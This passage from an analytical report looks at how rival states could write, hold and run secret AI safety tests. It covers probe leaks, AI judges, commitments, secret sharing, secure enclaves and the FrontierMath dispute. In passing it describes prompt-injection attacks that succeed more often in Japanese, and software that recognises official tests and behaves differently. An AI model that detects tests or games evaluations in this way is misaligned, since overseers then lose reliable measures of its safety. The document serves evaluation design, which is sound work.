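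The first test showed that teams need to agree on how to run and score the probes, as well as on the probes themselves. American, British and Singaporean teams gave the same model the same school mathematics problems, with eight worked examples each. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports initial scores of 96.4% for the American team, 94.8% for the British and 89.9% for the Singaporean. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together and found that their programs extracted the model's answers differently and allowed different lengths of reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

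On a reading test, the British team scored 73.3, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the American team 82.7. This time the gap came from the teams' choices rather than errors, as the Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and spent longer improving their instructions. With a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed only when the Americans ran the test. A panel should therefore approve the instructions, reasoning limits and scoring code together with the probes. Before the second test, the Network agreed on common software and instructions for the hacking problems, which it found saved time later.

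### Translating the probes

The OECD's PISA standards call for equivalent materials, which countries translate or adapt as appropriate. Participants in the second joint test produced over 6,000 new translations and found equivalence hard to achieve. Machine translation into Cantonese repeatedly produced Mandarin, and translated probes that kept English names mixed languages. Vij and colleagues conclude that literal translation is inadequate and that translators should adapt names, places and cultural references.

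Testing agents adds another difficulty because the tester also has to translate parts of their tools. Seah and colleagues describe names that were changed in the task but not in the tool the agent had to use, or in one language but not another, and some tools then failed. In one category of task, the scoring rules counted an inability to operate the tools as a safety failure, so a translator's mistake could make a model look dangerous. A panel could reduce this risk by having one translator from each side work independently and then compare versions, and by counting technical breakdowns separately from harmful acts.

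But adapting a probe to local life can make it easier or harder for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, a fraud task about a Kenyan mobile payment may differ in difficulty from one about an American bank cheque. PISA has the same problem and relies on its field trial to find questions that adaptation changed too much.

### Scoring the answers

Human scorers from different countries can apply the same rule differently. In the second joint test, a model gave similar answers in French and English about disabling copyright protection. The English scorer thought the answer too vague to act on, while the French scorer thought it detailed enough. The teams also found that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tend to avoid a direct "no", so a rule that looks only for explicit refusals would miss some of them.

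Testers increasingly use an AI judge, a model that scores another model's answers. Judges are cheap and can work without breaks, but they are not yet reliable across languages. In the second joint test, two models each answered the same 400 Japanese prompts. Human scorers found 111 of the 800 answers unacceptable, and the judge passed 59 of those. It did not reject any answers that the human scorers had found acceptable. Across languages, such disagreements most often arose because an answer began with a warning but then gave harmful information.

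UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that in the third test, two judges disagreed with human scorers on average about 23% and 28% of the time. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually more lenient than humans, but both were stricter for Mandarin. If a panel used judges like these without checking them, a model answering in Mandarin could fail where it would have passed in another language. The test was too small to show how general this difference is, but Chinese experts would want to check for it.

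Rivals would also have to decide whose model does the judging. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) ran an early experiment on this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers to 10,000 instructions and another copy on Claude's answers. Both copies then responded to the same 805 queries, and GPT-4o and Claude each judged which response was better. GPT-4o preferred the GPT-trained copy in 50.7% of cases, while Claude preferred it in 39.1%.

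They measured each judge's "self-bias" by comparing the votes for the copy trained on its answers:

self-bias = 100 × (own judge's votes − other judge's votes) / (own judge's votes + other judge's votes).

The GPT-trained copy got 407 votes from GPT-4o and 314 from Claude, a difference of 93 out of 721 votes, so GPT-4o's self-bias is 12.9%. The Claude-trained copy got 489 votes from Claude and 396 from GPT-4o, a difference of 93 out of 885 votes, so Claude's self-bias is 10.5%.

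The formula measures how far the judges disagree but cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from each one, so it doesn't establish that GPT-4o was the more biased judge. Each judge's votes add up to 803, so the difference of 93 has to be the same in both calculations, and the percentages differ only because the denominators do. If a perfectly fair judge had given the GPT-trained copy 314 votes, as Claude did, all the bias would be GPT-4o's.

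Averaging the two judges gives the GPT-trained copy 44.9%. To see what this achieves, suppose the copy deserves a score of q. Let s be a bias that both judges share, b₁ the first judge's bias towards the copy and b₂ the second's bias against it. The average is then

q + s + (b₁ − b₂)/2.

The judges' separate biases cancel if they are equal, but a shared bias, such as favoring long answers, remains in full. An American and a Chinese judge might share many such biases, especially if one developer trained its model on the other model's answers.

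The joint tests compared AI judges with human scorers, a more useful approach because it can show which is wrong. NAAIMES now recommends checking AI judges against human scorers on a representative sample. A panel should draw the scorers from both states and not let them know which model wrote each answer. In the second joint test, the scorers could see both the model's identity and the AI judge's verdict. The Japanese team suggested hiding both, and for the third test Singapore kept the verdicts off the main scoring sheet.

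### Piloting the probes and looking for unfair ones

A panel can find faulty probes by piloting them. In the hacking part of the third joint test, the models ran into faults in the simulated computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved those tasks another way, but the faults may have lowered their scores. A panel should pilot its probes on older models from both countries, and write down its criteria for rejecting a probe before it sees any results. Otherwise it could reject probes that embarrass one side by calling them faulty.

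Adjusting the test to suit a model also uses up probes. NAAIMES suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the items to improve instructions and settings and keeping 20–30% for the final score. At that rate, a panel that wants 200 scored probes needs about 670 to 1,000 in total.

School examiners use pilot results to search for differential item functioning (DIF), a statistical sign that a question is harder for one group than for another of equal overall ability. Suppose that 160 pupils from country A and 150 from country B answer a mathematics question. A's pupils get it right 69% of the time and B's 47%. That does not make the question unfair, because A's pupils may simply be better at mathematics. So the examiner compares pupils with similar total scores. (The numbers are invented.)

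| Total score on the test | A right | A wrong | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| High | 80 | 20 | 40 | 20 |

Among the low scorers, A's pupils have even odds of a right answer, while B's have odds of one to two. Among the high scorers, A's odds are four to one and B's are two to one. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio combines the rows:

α = Σ(ad/n) / Σ(bc/n).

In each row, a and b are A's right and wrong answers, c and d are B's, and n is the total. The top of the fraction is 30 × 60/150 + 80 × 20/160 = 12 + 10 = 22. The bottom is 30 × 30/150 + 20 × 40/160 = 6 + 5 = 11. So α is 2, which means that A's pupils have twice the odds of answering correctly as equally able pupils from B. A fair question would give a value near 1.

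PISA can keep such a question by giving it a separate difficulty for one country. An annex to its 2022 technical report lists these exceptions by country and language. In the notation CAISI uses for AI models, the question has one difficulty, δ, for most countries and another for the exceptional country. It still helps to rank pupils within that country, but adds little to comparisons with other countries.

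The method is much weaker for AI models, mainly because there are so few of them. Even with 310 pupils, the true ratio in the example could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 3.3. Suppose that six models from each country have similar total scores, and that five of A's and two of B's handle a probe correctly. The odds ratio is 5 × 4/(1 × 2) = 10, but if the probe were equally hard for both sides, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

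Many models also derive from one another. A developer may build several from the same base or train one on another's answers, so twelve models may provide much less independent evidence than twelve pupils. Running each model a thousand times would measure those twelve more precisely but wouldn't increase the number of models. DIF also uses the total score to decide which models are equally able. If every probe is biased in the same direction, the total score is biased too, and DIF won't detect it.

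A panel could instead change one feature of a probe, such as its language, and give both versions to the same model. The Japanese team did something similar in the second joint test. Attacks that hide instructions in a prompt succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. This comparison needs only one model, but it doesn't settle whether the probes are fair. The Japanese versions may have been easier attacks, or the model may have been less safe in Japanese. If the model was less safe, removing those probes would hide a danger to Japanese users. The panel can use statistics to choose which probes to reread, but people have to decide what is wrong with them.

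### Rules for approval

Suppose the panel now has 300 candidate probes, and B's model would give harmful help on 21 of them, or 7%, when the limit for passing is 5%. If approval must be unanimous, B's members can veto those 21, and A's members can veto every probe that A's model would fail. If they do, both models pass with perfect scores. Unanimity protects each side from unfair probes, but it also lets each side block fair ones.

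Majority voting avoids this in the Olympiad, where each country has at most one vote among many. It works less well with two dominant states. On a panel with five members from A, five from B and two from elsewhere, A's members and the two outsiders can outvote B if approval takes seven votes or fewer. If it takes eight or more, B's five members can block anything by voting together. Secret ballots might encourage members to vote on the merits, but a government that instructs its experts would probably still get most of their votes.

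As a compromise, each side may strike a limited number of probes, say 15 of the 300, without giving a reason. Suppose B's model fails 21 of the 300. If B's members know which ones, they can strike 15 of them. If A strikes 15 others, B's model then fails only 6 of the remaining 270, or 2.2%, and passes the test easily. But if B's members cannot try the probes on the model, and cannot tell from reading them which it will fail, their strikes will remove only about one of the 21. Strikes are therefore safe only while the members cannot contact anyone who has a copy of the model. A could also submit outrageous probes to use up B's strikes, so each side's proposals need a basic quality check before the strikes begin.

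The panel can also stop trying to agree on every probe. Each side writes 100, and the tester reports the results separately:

| Share of probes with harmful help | A's model | B's model |
|---|---|---|
| A's 100 probes | 4% | 11% |
| B's 100 probes | 9% | 3% |
| All 200 | 6.5% | 7% |

The combined result suggests that the models are about equally safe and both narrowly fail. The separate results show that each does much better on probes from its own side. Perhaps both sides wrote slanted probes, or both leaked their half to their own developers. In either case, neither government can present the results from its half as the full result. If only the average counts, each side gains by making its half as hard as possible for the other's model. If the panel instead discounts each model's result on its own side's probes, A and B are again testing each other's models with secret tests.

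The most workable rule for two rivals is probably for each side to write half of the probes and strike a few of the other side's. This rule cannot deadlock, and the results show how much the choice of author matters. It produces no single verdict when the two halves disagree, but a verdict that depended on who wrote the probes would not have persuaded the losing side.

### When the authors work for the tested states

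Under all these rules, some people who know the probes are paid by governments whose models will be tested with them. The panel can at least exclude developers' employees and ask members not to join a developer for a year or two after they leave. It should also exclude anyone who has recently written training material for one of the models. Bansal and Maini warn that such experts, even when acting in good faith, may favour models that answer as they would. Wohnig and colleagues suggest a board with rotating members from several institutions. Rotation makes it harder for one faction to take over, but it also means more people see the secret probes.

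The Olympiad relies on isolating the team leaders, who see the problems in advance, from their pupils. In 2026, in Shanghai, the leaders were due to arrive and receive the shortlist on 10 July, three days before the pupils arrived. They could not communicate with their pupils or deputies until the second and last paper ended on 16 July, except through the organisers in an emergency. A leader who comes without a deputy has to look after the pupils and so may not see the shortlist or join the jury until after the contest. A team that sits the papers remotely doesn't get the shortlist either.

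A jury that chooses from finished problems can tolerate six days of isolation. Writing good probes for AI agents can take months, which is too long to keep the writers in a guarded hotel. The Olympiad does not isolate the people who write its problems. Proposals for 2026 were due on 17 April, so each country knew its own problems for about three months before the contest. This does little harm because many countries submit proposals and only six problems are chosen. If 100 countries each sent six proposals, any one proposal would have a 1% chance of selection.

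A panel can imitate this by having authors work separately and drawing a few probes from a large pool. Suppose 40 authors each write 50 probes without seeing each other's work, and the panel draws 200 of the 2,000 at random. An author who leaks all 50 of their probes exposes about five of the final 200. If B's model would otherwise fail 14 of the 200, perfect answers on those five would hardly change its result.

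The risk is greater if B's government collects probes from all its authors. If they wrote half the pool, B's developers would know about 100 of the final 200. Perfect answers on those would cut the failures from 14 to about 7, or 3.5%, which is low enough to pass. Recruiting more authors from other countries would reduce this advantage. If B's authors wrote only a quarter of the pool, the failures would fall to about 10 or 11, and the model would still fail. Enlarging the pool would not help if B's authors still wrote half of it. A large and varied pool is still useful, because a developer who trains a model to refuse 1,000 different dangerous requests may make it safer.

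Reviewing is harder to divide up than writing. If a reviewer from B has to check every probe for fairness, B's reviewers will together see the whole pool. Nobody can stop an Olympiad pupil from learning, but an AI developer can hand over a fixed copy of a model before the reviewers see any probes, so that a later leak cannot help the copy under test. The copy has to include the safety filters, instructions and tools that go with the model, or the developer could still adjust those.

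The authors write the probes first, so that they cannot tailor them to the final version of a rival's model. They give the probes to a custodian, who can publish a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that later proves nobody changed them. The developers then hand over their models. Once they have done so, the reviewers enter isolation, check the pool and use their strikes. They stay isolated until the draw, because a reviewer who could contact home might have someone run the probes on another copy of the model and report which ones to strike. The draw should take equal numbers of probes from each side and a fixed number from each subject, using a source of randomness that neither side controls.

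This protects one round of testing. When the reviewers go home, they can tell their developers what they remember, and the developers may use it to train the next model. The Olympiad keeps its shortlist secret until the following year's contest ends, but a panel could not count on rival governments to do the same. It would be safest to retire every probe the reviewers have seen, including those not drawn. In the example, that means replacing 2,000 probes to get one test of 200. The panel could save work by showing the reviewers only a random 300 each time, so that the pool lasts for about six tests. But an unfair probe among the other 1,700 would then go unnoticed until a later round.

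## How a custodian can hold a secret test

An authoring panel may finish its probes months before anyone runs them. If either state keeps them in the meantime, the other will suspect that the keeper's developers have read them. A custodian that both states trust would remove this suspicion.

MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and academics, already does this job for AI developers. It holds the hidden part of AILuminate, which tests whether chatbots resist requests for harmful help in 12 categories, such as violent crime and indiscriminate weapons. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, public prompts let outsiders see what the test is like, and private ones produce the official results. Prompts also become stale over time. MLCommons' *Continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) describes measuring each prompt's quality to detect this and keeping replacements in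 reserve.

This custodian is not independent of the companies it tests. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the test, has authors from Google, Meta and NVIDIA. Competing companies can probably accept this because they all need a test that customers trust, but rival states would want to check every step the custodian takes.

### From deposit to publication

A test goes through six steps in custody. PeerBench, the platform that Wohnig and colleagues propose, includes most of them, but nobody has yet carried out the whole sequence for rival states.

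| Step | What the custodian must be unable to do | How the states can check |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Add, drop or reword probes | Authors keep fingerprints of the probes they handed in and compare them with the custodian's copy |
| Sealing | Change the test later without anyone noticing | The custodian publishes a commitment before any developer hands over a model |
| Storage | Read or copy the probes | The custodian has only an encrypted file, and other people hold the key in pieces |
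| Release | Open the test early, or give the tester a different one | Every key-holder records its consent, and the tester recomputes the commitment before starting |
| Retirement | Use the probes again | A public register gives each test a number and one date of use |
| Publication | Rewrite the test or withhold it | The agreement fixes a date, and anyone can then recompute the commitment |

Storage is the hardest step to check because a test's fingerprint can show that someone changed the test, but not that someone copied it. The states could look for signs of a leak afterwards by comparing a model's score on the stored probes with its score on new probes of the same kind, as *CoEval* did with science questions. It would be better to make sure that no single person can make a readable copy.

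When sealing the test, the custodian should fix the scoring program as well as the probes. PeerBench's commitment covers both, so an author cannot adjust the scoring after seeing how a model did. For a test between rivals, the commitment should also cover the pass mark.

Wohnig and colleagues argue that the fairest scores come from tests that are written before a model appears, given to all models at the same time, and never reused, but they call this extremely demanding. PeerBench therefore scores many new models at once on tests that earlier models have already taken, and accepts that a model's first score may be too high if its developer has learned the questions from an earlier round. Two states need far fewer results than a public leaderboard, so they could probably set fixed dates on which both sides' models take the same test.

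The developer also has to give up control of the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that Volkswagen's cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and behaved differently during it. An AI developer would not need such software to cheat, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and runs the model itself. It could also sell a different version afterwards. If the developer published a fingerprint of the tested model on the day of the test, an inspector with access to the version on sale could check whether it is the same model.

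Once a test is retired, PeerBench publishes the questions, the models' answers, the reviews and the logs, so that anyone can look for unfair items. A test about biological weapons may be too dangerous to publish. In that case, the custodian could let experts from both governments read the retired test in its building and recompute the commitment there.

### What a commitment proves

A commitment is a short fingerprint that the custodian publishes while the test itself stays secret:

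c = H(t, r).

Here t is the whole test, r is a long random number and H is a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, gives a string of 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) compares a commitment to a locked box whose contents the recipient cannot see and the sender can no longer change.

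Suppose that a test has only one probe, "Write a program that switches off a hospital's alarms", and that r is 83051. On 1 March, the custodian computes c, which begins with 7c1e, and both governments write it down. B hands over its model on 1 April. After the test, the custodian reveals t and r, and B runs H on them itself. If all 64 characters match, this is the probe from 1 March. If the custodian had changed "alarms" to "pumps" in April, B would get a different string. (The case and the fingerprint are invented.)

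The random number prevents guessing. Without it, B could list ten million likely probes, compute their fingerprints in seconds, and check for a match. The five-digit number in the example is much too short, because B could try all 100,000 possibilities for every probe on its list. Real systems use random numbers with more than 70 digits.

The match proves that the test the custodian reveals is the one it fixed by 1 March. It also proves that the test writers did not fit the probes to the model, but only if nobody outside B had access to the model before then and the writers had not practised on a closely related one.

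The match does not prove that the test stayed secret. It also does not prove that the test was fair, because a custodian can commit to 200 slanted probes as easily as to 200 good ones. A dishonest custodian could also publish commitments to ten different tests, run them all, and reveal only the one that B's model failed, so the states should allow only one commitment per round.

It also leaves open whether the tester used the committed test. As Rajore and colleagues point out, a dishonest owner could show a good test to an auditor and then run a bad one on the model. They propose giving the auditor and the model's developer the same commitment, and then proving that the test in use matches it. The owner can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. If the test runs in a secure enclave, the enclave can recompute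 the commitment before the test starts.

Commitments can help a little with fairness if the custodian makes a separate one for each probe. An auditor then picks some probes at random, and the custodian opens only those. If the auditor finds no fault in k of them, at least α% of the whole set is sound, except with a probability of about

(α/100)^k.

For α = 95 and k = 100, this is 0.95^100, so if 5% or more of the probes were faulty, 100 random checks would miss all of them at most about 0.6% of the time. Rare faults are harder to catch. If 20 probes in a pool of 2,000 were unfair, reviewers who saw a random 300 would miss all 20 about 4% of the time.

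The calculation depends on an auditor being able to recognise a faulty probe by reading it. An auditor can catch a wrong answer key this way, but not a bias in the test as a whole, where every probe is reasonable but most happen to suit American models.

### Who holds the key

The custodian should encrypt the test and give the key to others so that the custodian cannot read the test. Secret sharing divides the key among several holders, and a set number of them must act together to use it. The holders could be, for example, an American official, a Chinese official and a neutral official.

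If any two of the three holders should be able to open the file, the key can be the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis. For example, if the key is 7 and the line rises by 3 at each step, it passes through 10, 13 and 16. Each holder gets one of these numbers and its position on the line. The American with 10 and the Chinese official with 13 can work out that the line rises by 3, then subtract 3 from 10 to get 7. The neutral official with only 16 cannot tell how steep the line is, so the key could be anything. (Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock, so that one share reveals nothing about the key.) If all three holders should be needed, the simplest method is to encrypt the file three times, with a different holder's key each time.

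The choice decides who can cheat and who can obstruct:

| Shares needed | Who can open the test early | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | Any two holders | Any two holders |
| 3 of 3 | Only all three together | Any one holder |
| 4 of 5, with three neutral holders | Any four holders | Any two holders |

If any two of the three holders can open the test, China has to worry that the American and neutral holders will open it without China and pass the probes to American developers, and the United States has the same worry about the Chinese and neutral holders. If all three shares are required, no one can open the test without both states, but either state can withhold its share at the last minute to block a test that it expects its model to fail.

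If there are n holders and t of them must agree, then t holders can open the test early and n − t + 1 can block it. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, so for a given number of holders, making the test harder to open early makes it easier to block. Adding neutral holders can make both harder. If four of five holders must agree, neither rival can block the test alone, and an American holder who wanted to open it without China would have to win over all three neutral officials.

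For a secret test, requiring all three shares to decrypt it is probably safer than requiring any two. A single holder can then refuse, but the refusal is public, and the agreement could deny a certificate to any model whose government blocks the test. With a two-share rule, two dishonest holders can combine their shares in secret. They would also need a copy of the encrypted file, so the custodian should keep the file and hold no share. The drawback of requiring all three is that one lost share destroys the test, and the panel would then need a spare test.

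None of this protects copies that the authors kept, or what they remember. Secret sharing also stops protecting the probes once the holders use the key. Somebody has to decrypt the test to run it, and whoever controls the computer that runs it can copy everything.

### Replacing the custodian with a chip

A secure enclave is meant to close that gap. It is a protected area of a computer. The computer's operator cannot read what is inside the enclave, and others can check the software it runs.

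The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip uses them to make a signing key, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate confirming that the key is genuine. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. It also computes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the list of fingerprints. A user compares this list with the fingerprints of software they have inspected and trust, and sends in their probes only if they match. The user also supplies a fresh random number for the chip to sign, so that nobody can pass off an old list as a new one.

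With an enclave, the three key-holders never have to meet. Each could check the signed list and send their share of the key directly to the enclave, which would assemble the key, recompute the commitment, run the probes, send out the agreed result and shut down. Nobody has tried this combination with rival states, but two groups have tested the enclave itself.

In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software called PySyft, tried the method with UK AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, explains that the trial used no real secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's own, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for UK AISI's secret questions. Moving the files and running the test took just over one minute of the 28-minute process, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the code. Services at Microsoft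 and NVIDIA checked the enclave's signatures. The evaluators could see how the model was built, which a company would normally want to hide.

### The double-blind pilot

In 2026, Google repeated the experiment with real secrets on both sides. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced it on 27 August, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the technical details. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model whose weights it does not publish. MLCommons supplied prompts from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had processed before. The prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, ran the prompts on the model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI) ran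 a separate test with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

MLCommons took some care to keep its reserve prompts secret. Its suppliers wrote them under strict non-disclosure agreements, and MLCommons did not share them widely with its own working groups, whose members include employees of AI companies.

The procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator prepares the prompts and the scoring code.
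2. One of them starts an enclave and pays for it. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Each asks the enclave for the signed fingerprint of its software and checks it.
4. If necessary, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the test, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
5. Each uploads its secret files and its code, and may black out passages of code that contain trade secrets.
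6. Each reads the other's code and approves it. Software checks that the blacked-out passages use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever the two sides have agreed should receive it.

AVERI's staff encrypted the prompts, decrypted Gemini's answers and judged them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers, and the evaluators did not see the model's weights. Trask and colleagues publish no scores and do not say how many prompts AVERI used, so the pilot provides evidence about the testing system but not about Gemini's safety.

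The pilot did not fully follow the sixth step of the procedure. Gemini needs some of Google's own code, and replacing it with open-source parts would have taken too much work. Therefore, neither AVERI nor the software that checks blacked-out passages could inspect all the code that ran next to AVERI's prompts. Google told AVERI this, and AVERI accepted it. A rival state would have more reason to refuse, because a few hidden lines could store the probes in the enclave's output.

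Trask and colleagues admit two further weaknesses. Google publishes the source of the enclave's operating system and its expected fingerprints, but outsiders cannot rebuild an identical version because the build process needs Google's private signing keys. They have to trust Google, and the outside experts who checked the process, that the fingerprints belong to the published source. Google's services also signed and verified the report on the enclave's software, so users had to rely on Google to confirm that the enclave was genuine.

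An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the company that runs the computer and the company that made the chip work together against the user. In the pilot, Google owned the model, ran the computer, wrote the code that nobody could inspect and helped verify the enclave. There is no sign that Google abused this position, and it had a strong interest in showing that the method works. But if China's government tested Gemini this way, it would be relying on Google to confirm that Google could not see the questions.

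Other organisations could take over running and verifying the enclave. Trask and colleagues plan to address the security gaps and to move from one graphics chip to the large clusters that the biggest models need. They consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing costs, which rise by less than 5%. Rivals would probably take even longer over both the agreements and the review.

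### Would China accept an American enclave?

Even setting Google aside, the enclave in the pilot relied on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA graphics chip. The 2024 trial used AMD and NVIDIA chips. All three chipmakers are American. Their signatures show that an enclave is genuine. Trask and colleagues note that the lowest layers of the processor's software are closed, so users have to trust the manufacturer.

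A Chinese official would have to consider whether Washington could persuade or force one of these companies to sign an attestation for a fake enclave. If it could, American officials could read the weights of a Chinese model while every check still passed. China's government does not seem to have said whether it would accept such an arrangement, but it seems unlikely to do so for a model it considers strategic. The United States is unlikely to trust a Chinese chip either.

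Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is fairly optimistic about using enclaves for commercial models but not for state secrets. Companies designed enclaves for business customers, and Harack thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on them to withstand a determined effort by the United States or China. The tested state has more to lose from a weak enclave than the state that wrote the test, because the probes have to stay secret only until both sides' models have taken the test, whereas stolen weights remain useful for as long as the model does.

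If the test ran on one American and one Chinese enclave and both gave the same result, neither side could easily have falsified it. But the probes and the weights would then be in two places, and either country's chip makers might be able to read them.

Secure multi-party computation avoids trusting any chip maker. The developer and the evaluator each keep their own secrets on their own computers, and exchange encrypted messages until they have jointly computed the result. Rajore and colleagues compared this method with an ordinary computer run by a trusted third party and with an enclave, using Llama 2 7B, a small open model, and 5,153 questions:

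| Method | Whom the two sides must trust | Time per question | Data sent in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third party's computer | The third party | 0.053 seconds | 26 gigabytes |
| Enclave | The chip maker or the operator | 0.054 seconds | 26 gigabytes |
| Multi-party computation | Nobody, if the encryption holds and both follow the protocol | 12.3 seconds | 199,000 gigabytes |

At these speeds, the whole test would take less than five minutes in an enclave and more than 17 hours with multi-party computation. Each answer is only the last word of a passage, so long answers from a model many times larger would take far longer. The fastest versions of multi-party computation also require both sides to know how the model is built and to follow the protocol honestly. Rivals would need a version that doesn't rely on honesty, and such versions exist. Multi-party computation could suit a short test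 with brief answers, but hardly one in which an AI agent spends hours attacking a simulated network.

Harack proposes replacing trust in a chip maker with a neutral data centre that both states oversee. B would run its model on hardware that produces commitments, which identify the model exactly without revealing anything about it. Later, B would bring the model to the data centre, where the commitments would be used to confirm that it was the right one. A would bring its secret probes, and only the agreed result would leave. An advantage of a data centre is that each side can post its own people there and examine the equipment. But the states would still need to get chips from somewhere, and Harack expects a full system to take a few years of research and engineering. Bucknall and colleagues mention a simpler option, a neutral intermediary who sees everything and reports to each side what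 it needs to know. That needs no new technology, but both states would have to trust the intermediary, and the hardware was supposed to remove the need for a trusted custodian.

For now, developers usually run outside tests on their own computers and promise not to keep the questions. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that evaluators can verify such promises. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI tested OpenAI's o3 model only on their "semi-private" questions, not on the fully private set. Two rivals could likewise hold back their best probes until they have an enclave or a building that both accept.

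### FrontierMath

A dispute in January 2025 involved a custody failure that none of this technology would have prevented. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, had announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult math problems written for it by mathematicians. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, far more than earlier models.

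Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for the benchmark, owned them, and had access to the questions and solutions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the partnership publicly. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Epoch then disclosed the partnership, but not OpenAI's ownership of the problems or its access to them. Many of the mathematicians had not known that an AI company was paying, although the contract allowed Epoch to tell them that much.

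Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had the dataset and had run the o3 test itself, and that Epoch had not yet verified the 25% score. The economist Paul Romer quotes the message in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. In the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the post that set out the complaint, Epoch replied that it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI not to train models on the problems. A reader advised Epoch to get that in writing. Epoch also mentioned a separate set of problems that OpenAI had not seen, but later clarified that it was still finalising this set.

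An OpenAI researcher denied that the company had trained on the problems or used them to guide the development of o3, and nobody has shown otherwise. But a developer can benefit from a test without training on it. A comment on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* points out that a company that can run a benchmark whenever it likes can see which changes to a model raise the score and keep those. Other developers did not have this opportunity because Epoch needed OpenAI's written permission to give them the questions.

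Epoch set aside 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions, and planned to use them to test OpenAI's models and others independently. It promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish the same information. It also contacted the mathematicians individually to answer their concerns. OpenAI kept ownership of all the problems, including the 50, and commissioned harder ones.

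The 50 problems are a fairly weak check, because OpenAI could still ask its own mathematicians to solve them and because the set is small. If a model can really solve 25% of such problems, chance alone could put its score anywhere from about 13% to 37%. A score near zero would have exposed serious cheating, but a modest advantage would have gone unnoticed.

The failure was in the contract, which gave OpenAI, the company being tested, ownership of the test and a say over when the public learned of it. A commitment would not have helped, because nobody accused Epoch of changing the problems. Neither would an enclave or a divided key, since OpenAI got its copy under the contract. Even if OpenAI never misused its access, Epoch could not prove it.

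The custodian of a test between rival states should therefore own the sealed probes, or hold them for the panel, whoever pays. It should be able to publish its funding, its contracts and a list of everyone with access without a funder's permission. Authors should see these terms before they write anything. Disclosure lets others take a conflict of interest into account, though it does not remove the conflict. For example, OpenMined names Google among the early funders of PySyft, the software that protected AVERI's prompts from Google.

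Rival states could also pay equal amounts into a common fund, several years in advance. Otherwise, a government that disliked a result could stop paying just before the next test.

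## How reference laboratories get rival states to accept a result

A custodian can keep a test secret until both sides' models take it, but someone still has to run the test and score the answers. If that tester is American, China may suspect the tester of skewing the results even if it trusts the test itself. Weapons inspectors and anti-doping officials have faced similar suspicion for decades. They send samples to reference laboratories, whose results several parties have agreed in advance to accept.

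### How a chemical laboratory qualifies

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that states keep to the treaty banning those weapons. It sends samples that need off-site analysis to laboratories that its Director-General has designated. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 of them in 24 states. China, Russia, the United States, India and South Korea have two each, and Iran has one.

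Few of these laboratories are neutral in the sense of belonging to neither side. One of the Chinese laboratories is part of the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, one of the Russian ones belongs to the defence ministry, and Britain's is at Porton Down, the government's centre for defence against chemical weapons. The OPCW asks them to prove their competence in tests that they prepare and mark for each other.

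To gain designation, a laboratory needs outside accreditation of its quality controls. It must also have taken at least three of the last five proficiency tests, in which it analyses samples whose contents the testers already know. Its last three grades must be three As, or two As and a B. Once designated, it must normally take at least one test a year.

The OPCW holds two such tests a year for environmental samples such as soil and water. In the test that ended in March 2026, a South Korean laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one marked the reports, according to the OPCW (2026). The samples contained seven chemicals linked to chemical weapons, such as thiodiglycol, from which a state can make mustard gas. Thirty other laboratories took part, five of them as ungraded trial participants.

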